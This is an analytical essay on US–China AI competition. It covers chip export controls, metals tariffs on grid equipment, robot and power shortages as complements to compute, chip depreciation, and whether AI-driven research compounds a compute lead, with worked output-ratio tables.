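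The metals tariffs already produce similar problems for the grid. Under the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens Tariffs on Steel, Aluminum, and Copper Imports* (2026), announced on 2 April, the tariff is 50% on imported steel coils, 25% on most other goods made substantially of these metals, and, through 2027, 15% on some grid equipment. The lower rate was a concession to buyers, but it can leave American transformer makers worse off than foreign ones. If imported metal accounts for more than 30% of a transformer's pre-tariff cost, the American manufacturer pays more in metal tariffs than a foreign competitor pays on the finished product.

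The tariff relief may also end too early to help. The standard rates return on 1 January 2028, according to EY's *US presidential proclamation modifies Section 232 tariffs on steel, aluminum, copper* (2026), but a large transformer ordered in December 2026 would arrive around May 2029, given the typical wait of 128 weeks.

In June the administration widened the concessions. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Updates Tariffs on Steel, Aluminum, and Copper Imports* (2026) lowers the tariff on farm machinery from 25% to 15% and extends the 15% rate to bulldozers and forklifts from countries with trade deals. Foreign makers of capital equipment can pay 10% if at least 85% of the equipment's steel or aluminium, by weight, is American.

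Supporters of protection reasonably argue that without some assurance of future sales, nobody will build a gear grinder factory in Ohio, and America will still depend on imports in ten years. A production subsidy can give the same assurance without raising prices for the machines' users. But a subsidy's cost appears in the federal budget, where Congress has to vote for it, while a tariff's cost is spread across thousands of purchase orders, which may be why governments so often choose tariffs.

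### China's programmes

Beijing's "AI Plus" plan covers far more than science. It aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027, a target that Goujon and colleagues call vague and hard to quantify. In practice, Chinese companies offer cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, so a factory can use AI without buying much compute. China is also investing in factory automation and allocating radio spectrum for connected industries. Its electronics manufacturers can quickly redesign robots and increase production.

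In the illustrative chip-poor country, doubling complements raises output by 5%, while doubling chips raises it by 83%. By this reasoning, China's chip funds address its shortage, while more robots add to an input it already has in abundance. China has other good reasons to make robots, such as exports and a shrinking workforce. Developing models that need little compute is also a sensible response to a lack of chips.

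China's experience also shows how industrial policy can go wrong. Its capacity to make older types of chip grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, according to CSIS, and many of the data centres it built in western provinces sat idle. Goujon and colleagues think China could also end up with robotics and connected-device factories it can't use if richer countries close their markets. A government that subsidises a scarce input on this scale can easily keep paying for it after a different input has become the bottleneck.

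### Pair, pool or govern in layers

The researchers at CSIS want to combine denial with building capacity. *Securing the AGI Laurel* (Harithas) describes controls as a way to raise the cost of competing until improvised collections of chips are no longer enough. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) is less optimistic. He thinks controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and he wants fewer, better-targeted restrictions and sustained investment in innovation. FDD (2025) is more confident in denial, but also values the time it gives America and its allies to expand their own supplies.

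The multiplication in the table supports pairing export controls with efforts to ease America's own shortages, provided that the controls don't provoke cuts in the supply of the complementary inputs America is trying to build up. A government that wants to tighten chip controls should ideally secure its magnet supply first.

Goujon and colleagues argue that no Western country can match China's scale on its own. They want the United States and its partners to pool their demand as well as their production, so that a magnet factory in Australia or a robot factory in Japan has enough customers to bring down its costs. They also want the partners to agree on standards that keep risky Chinese equipment out of their networks, and on a collective response if Beijing cuts off supplies.

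A pooled market with allies fits the production function well, because allies already make many of the complements America lacks. Current American policy only partly supports such a market. The June tariff cut rewards countries with trade deals, and the robotics talks could produce something similar. But the FCC's July ban on new foreign-made mobile robots counts Japanese and German parts as foreign, which discourages the purchases a pooled market would need. Excluding Chinese equipment would also raise costs for every member, at least until the new factories were running.

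Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling, more efficient algorithms and the growing importance of adoption have made chips an outdated chokepoint. It proposes three layers of control instead: thresholds on the compute used to train powerful models, limits on who can run which queries and at what scale, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. Together, these would be harder to get round than a single control if allied governments applied the same rules.

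The argument about algorithms is weaker than it looks, because if a better algorithm halves the compute each AI worker needs, both countries can run twice as many workers and the ratio between them stays the same. Better algorithms help China catch up only if Chinese companies find savings that American companies don't copy. The proposals on cloud access are more persuasive, and the November rule on remote access was a step toward them. Limits on queries would make it harder to misuse American models, but they would do little to slow Chinese factories that run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers.

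## Whether shortages delay a chip lead or remove it

A country with ten times its rival's chips gains little from them while robots are scarce, but it could gain a great deal once robots become plentiful. By then the rival may have acquired more chips of its own, and the leader's original ones may have worn out. Whether the shortage delays the lead or removes it depends on how fast each country's supply of robots and other complements grows, how fast the rival closes the chip gap, and how fast chips wear out or become obsolete.

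### A shortage that ends

The table applies the earlier formula, with a = 0.5 and sigma = 0.5, to a leader and a rival that start with equal complements.

| What happens | Leader's chips | Rival's chips | Leader's complements | Rival's complements | Output ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Complements grow tenfold in both countries | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |
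| Complements grow a hundredfold in both | 10 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 9.2 |
| Complements grow tenfold in both, and the chip lead shrinks to 3 to 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Only the rival's complements grow | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.0 |

If complements grow a hundredfold and the chip gap stays the same, the leader gets almost the full tenfold advantage, so the shortage has only delayed it. If the chip lead shrinks to 3 to 1 before complements have grown tenfold, the leader's advantage in output hardly changes. If only the rival gets more complements, both sides' output is equal, as in the earlier example. For factory robots, the United States and China are closest to this last case.

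The next table shows what happens year by year when both countries' complements grow at the same rate. The leader's chips stay at 10.

| Years from now | Complements grow 50% a year, rival's chips don't grow | Complements grow 50% a year, rival's chips grow 20% | Complements and rival's chips both grow 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

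When complements grow by 50% a year and the rival's chips by 20%, the leader's advantage peaks at about 2.3 in the fifth year and then declines. When both grow by 20%, it shrinks from the start. If the rival's chips grow at that rate, the leader's advantage increases only if complements grow by more than about 25% a year.

### How fast complements grow

The leader's chips won't stay at 10. If both countries double their chips and add no robots, the output ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.4, because the extra AI labour makes the shortage worse. Complements therefore have to grow faster than chips to ease the shortage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, while American factories installed 12% more robots in 2025 than in 2024. Robots are probably getting scarcer relative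 to AI labour, though not by the full difference between these figures, because many of the new chips go to software and model training, where robots hardly matter.

The stock of chips can't grow at that pace for long. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning and using new compute. If OpenAI's stock of compute kept growing 2.2 times a year, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to around 2035. Robots and laboratories have a better chance of catching up with chips once chip growth slows.

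Shortages of different inputs will also end at different times. *Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios for advanced AI, doesn't expect energy to be a big obstacle in 2027 or 2028. Carnegie Endowment (2026) is less optimistic. It reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but calls this lead fragile because grid capacity, permits and political opposition are becoming tighter constraints. Large gas turbines take four to seven years to arrive, so some American sites will probably be short of power well after 2028.

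A shortage of factory robots could last much longer. If the supply of robots and similar equipment grew 25% a year faster than AI labour, a sharp change from today, the ratio of equipment to AI labour would take about ten years to rise tenfold. It would rise sooner if AI took over much of the work of designing and running robot factories, and China would be well placed to benefit because it already has the suppliers.

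### How fast China closes the gap

Estimates of the present gap differ. *America and China*, an article by the analyst Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, says the United States has roughly seven times China's compute, while *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the figure at about nine times.

China's own chip factories are not closing the gap yet. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Despite this fivefold increase, the total computing power of Huawei's chips falls from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia is making more chips and better ones. Goujon and colleagues' top estimate for 2027 is enough dies for more than 6 million Huawei chips. At the computing power per chip that CFR assumes, that would still be only about 3% of Nvidia's total. David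 Feith, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

China has had much more success getting access to chips made for other buyers. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is enough power for over a million H100s, or for fewer of the newer chips, which use more power each.

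How much of this supply Washington allows is the main difference between Rhodium Group's two policy scenarios.

In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through large American cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7x in 2027 and then shrinks.

In the enforcement scenario, the administration and Congress restrict remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for Nvidia's H200. The gap in 2027 is then 12x instead of 6x. This doubling fits Grunewald's estimate well, since halving a country's compute doubles the gap. After that, Chinese production matters most.

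Both scenarios require the United States to prevent smuggling and unregulated rental, which it has not managed so far. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the White House keeps changing whose advice it follows.

In the production function, the effects of Rhodium's gaps for 2030 depend heavily on whether other inputs are still scarce. The leader again has 10 units of chips, and both countries have the same amounts of other inputs.

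| Policy and Chinese chip production | Chip gap in 2030 | Output ratio if K = 1 | Output ratio if K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional, fast growth | 3x | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Transactional, slow growth | 5x | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Strict enforcement, fast growth | 5x | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Strict enforcement, slow growth | 17x | 2.5 | 9.0 |

While complements to chips are scarce, the United States' relative output is about twice as high in its best outcome as in its worst. Once complements are plentiful, it is more than four times as high. Chip policy in 2027 could therefore look unimportant at the time but matter a lot later, as long as the gap it creates lasts.

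China could also gain ground by pooling its chips. According to the AI Futures Project, Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI has 5–10% and DeepSeek has barely 1%. In the project's scenario, China holds 15% and puts two thirds of it into a single national effort. That effort would have 10% of the world's advanced compute, matching the high estimate for OpenAI, without China buying more chips. The pooled chips would no longer be available for ordinary commercial work, so the national gap that Heim cared about would remain.

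### How long chips last

A chip can stop being useful because it breaks or because a newer chip does the same work more cheaply. Large cloud companies write their chips off over four to six years. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a public dispute between these firms and investors over whether the chips last that long. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, uses chip lifetimes of three to seven years to allow for failures and obsolescence.

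Old chips are quite durable. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017, that ran continuously for a year. The operators recorded 58 incidents but had to replace only eight parts, one of them an AI chip. The weakest V100s may have failed before anyone could resell them, so this record probably overstates how durable V100s are. But at Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, operators keep chips busy 85–94% of the time for five or six years and then give them lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

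Chips become obsolete sooner for the most demanding work. IFP, a Washington think tank, found that earlier generations were used to train frontier models for roughly four years. In December 2025, Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, still made up most of the chips in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters.

A chip bought in December 2026 should be useful for frontier training until about 2030 and for ordinary work for at least a couple of years after that. If connecting it to the grid takes two years, its owner loses half the time it could be used for frontier training. If the owner wants to use it to direct robots that won't exist in large numbers until 2037, the chip will probably have been scrapped by then.

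If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, today's chips will make up about 0.3% of the stock in five years, even if none break. A trained model doesn't preserve the lead for long either. US national accountants assume that software lasts three to five years, which implies that it loses 33–55% of its value each year.

A country keeps a chip lead only if it keeps buying more chips than its rival. Suppose chips last five years, the leader buys two units a year and the rival buys 0.2. The leader then has a stock of 10 units and the rival has 1. If the rival also starts buying two units a year, the leader will have 3.6 times the rival's stock after one year, 1.6 times after three, and the same amount after five.

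Chipmaking capacity lasts longer than chips do, because a factory can keep replacing the ones that wear out. It also takes years to build, so chip production now limits how fast the world can add AI compute, according to CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank. If the robot shortage ends in 2037, an AI chip sold to China in 2027 will add almost nothing to Chinese output by then, while a lithography machine sold the same year could still be printing new chips. The machine will be several generations old, so its chips may not compete with the best, but they could still run a great many factory robots.

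If the shortage is long, this strengthens the case for controls on chipmaking tools relative to controls on chips. Chip controls matter more for work that can use the chips right away, above all AI research.

### Does a temporary lead compound?

Supporters of chip controls often argue that the leader can turn a few years of extra compute into a more lasting advantage, so it doesn't have to hold on until the shortage ends. Heim argues in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, republished by ChinaTalk, that AI workers raise productivity and innovation, so the advantage grows over time. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in staying ahead, contrasts two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies defend their compute lead. In the other, China catches up with or overtakes American AI, partly by using American compute.

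The quickest route runs through AI research, since it needs hardly any robots. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this loop has to be before progress speeds up on its own, with no growth in human researchers or chips. They multiply three numbers:

strength of the loop = return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI

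- **Return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
- **The effect of AI on research** is the gain in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks. Since the launch of coding agents, it has been about 9%.
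- **The effect of algorithms on AI** is about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds roughly 4.5 points to the index.

The product is about 0.6. If researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms, AI becomes 4.5 points more capable on the index, which raises research productivity by about 50%. But ideas get harder to find, and keeping up the same rate of progress would take a 100% rise. So the loop speeds up research but doesn't sustain itself. For the product to reach 1, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% instead of 9%.

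The 9% is a rough figure based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues say it has been rising. They also quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Several bottlenecks could stop AI from continuing to accelerate its own development. Researchers need compute for experiments, and nobody has established how well AI labour can replace it. AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training a model involves two steps that use equal compute, and AI makes one a hundred times more efficient, the total compute needed falls by only about half because the other step hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven improvements like this to produce growth spurts that then stall.

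Other recent work describes similar limits. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that a big gain in one generation of AI doesn't necessarily make the next arrive sooner, partly because checking the results may require more resources. A July report by Phil Trammell for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), argues that limits on running research in parallel could delay runaway progress even after AI has automated the research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that open-ended improvement requires either an ingredient that current systems lack or a continuing supply of data, compute or contact with an environment. In chemistry and robotics, that contact depends on laboratories and robots.

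A compute lead still helps research when the loop has a strength of 0.6. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which could make its research about 1.9 times as fast. In this estimate, speed rises roughly with the square root of compute because research parallelises imperfectly. After three years at that pace, the American laboratory would have done work that would take its competitor 5.7 years, extending its lead by 2.7 years.

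A large American lead in compute has so far come with only a short lead in models. Dan Wang puts the lead in models at six to nine months, despite a roughly sevenfold lead in compute, and the AI Futures Project expects a Chinese lag of three to six months, with a fivefold American lead in compute. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, gives a plausible reason: new algorithmic ideas spread across borders within months or even weeks, through publications, open models and researchers who change jobs. If China can copy any advance within nine months, the American lead in *ideas* can't grow much beyond nine months, however fast American laboratories work.

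Secrecy could change this, because a company that used its best model only for its own research would give competitors less to copy. But a research lead is easier to steal than a lead in compute. Parrack, who favours deliberately slowing frontier research, warns that China could take most of the research lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that define it, and that American laboratories are not on course to protect them from theft by a state.

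Faster AI research may also do little for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training code run faster, from broad ones that raise economic output. AI could improve rapidly at narrow tasks while hospitals and building sites stayed much the same. A lead can also compound through the economy, as higher output pays for more chips and data, but this is slower and depends directly on complements such as robots. Companies that can't find enough robots to work with their AI will earn less from it and have less to spend on chips.

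### What slow complements give the rival

The AI Futures Project expects China to become independent in chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforces its controls strictly. The United States has the advantage if AI research accelerates dramatically before then, but the project thinks China will be in a strong position if the acceleration comes only in the 2030s.

In the physical economy, the tenfold improvement arrives around 2037 if complements outgrow AI labour by 25% a year, which is an optimistic assumption. China would already have had its own chip supply for several years by then under loose controls. Strict controls would delay that supply until about 2037, so the United States might benefit from its lead only briefly. If the shortage ended in 2031, it would have much longer to use that lead.

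Jones and Tonetti offer a reason to expect long shortages. They estimate that if American businesses had used machines only for the tasks machines did in 1950, even with all the later improvements to those machines, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the gains came from giving machines new tasks. AI labour will likewise have to spread from software to construction, nursing and repairs, where much of the work requires robots or reorganised firms. In their scenario where AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. No chip bought this decade will still matter then, and even today's lithography monopoly seems unlikely to last that long.

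When the other inputs AI needs are slow to arrive, China benefits only if it uses the time to expand chip production. It benefits less in work that needs few of those inputs, where the United States can use its lead now. Parrack calculates that if China used half its compute for research and one American laboratory used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI. If three laboratories each used that amount, it would have 15 times as much. A government could use this compute to run AI workers that find and repair security holes in software, without waiting for robots.

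### Too late or too early?

In a 2025 online debate, a policy researcher argued that chip policy matters little on any timeline. If AI transforms the world within two or three years, it is too late to change where the chips are, because factories and power plants take longer than that to build. If AI only adds a few percentage points a year to economic growth, it will spread everywhere before any country gains a decisive advantage, and the countries that use it best will win. On this view, chips will go wherever they are most profitable, and export bans act as a large tax on that trade, much as sanctions have lowered the price Russia gets for its oil without stopping the sales.

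Two specialists in chip policy replied. One objected that the argument jumps from a very short timeline to a very long one and skips the decade in between, when China will probably still be unable to make enough good chips. Controls can matter in that period without stopping every shipment. Russia, for example, was selling its oil for $15–20 a barrel less than the world price. The same specialist argued that a country can't adopt AI widely without the compute to run it, so owning chips and adopting AI are not really alternatives.

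The other specialist expected controls on chips to affect AI systems sooner than controls on the machines that make them. Buying and installing chips takes six to twelve months, and developing a model with them takes another six to eighteen, so a chip ban should have an effect within a year or two. New controls on chipmaking machines would start to have an effect around 2030, but it could last into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

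The original author then conceded that export controls on chips probably would matter, partly because Chinese companies face more obstacles to renting foreign compute than the author had first assumed. But the author still doubted that moving chip production to the United States would achieve much, and thought the wider question would stay unresolved until someone modelled how each policy would work on each timeline.

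Later evidence supports both sides. Almost half of China's compute is smuggled or rented, so the prediction of large-scale evasion was right. But if enforcement could double the gap by 2027, as Rhodium estimates, governments have more control over where chips end up than the oil comparison suggests.

In the worked example, the chip lead is worth most if complements such as robots and laboratories become plentiful in the early 2030s, after new controls on chipmaking machines have begun to work but before China can do without foreign machines. That window is fairly narrow, and nobody knows whether the complements will become plentiful in time.
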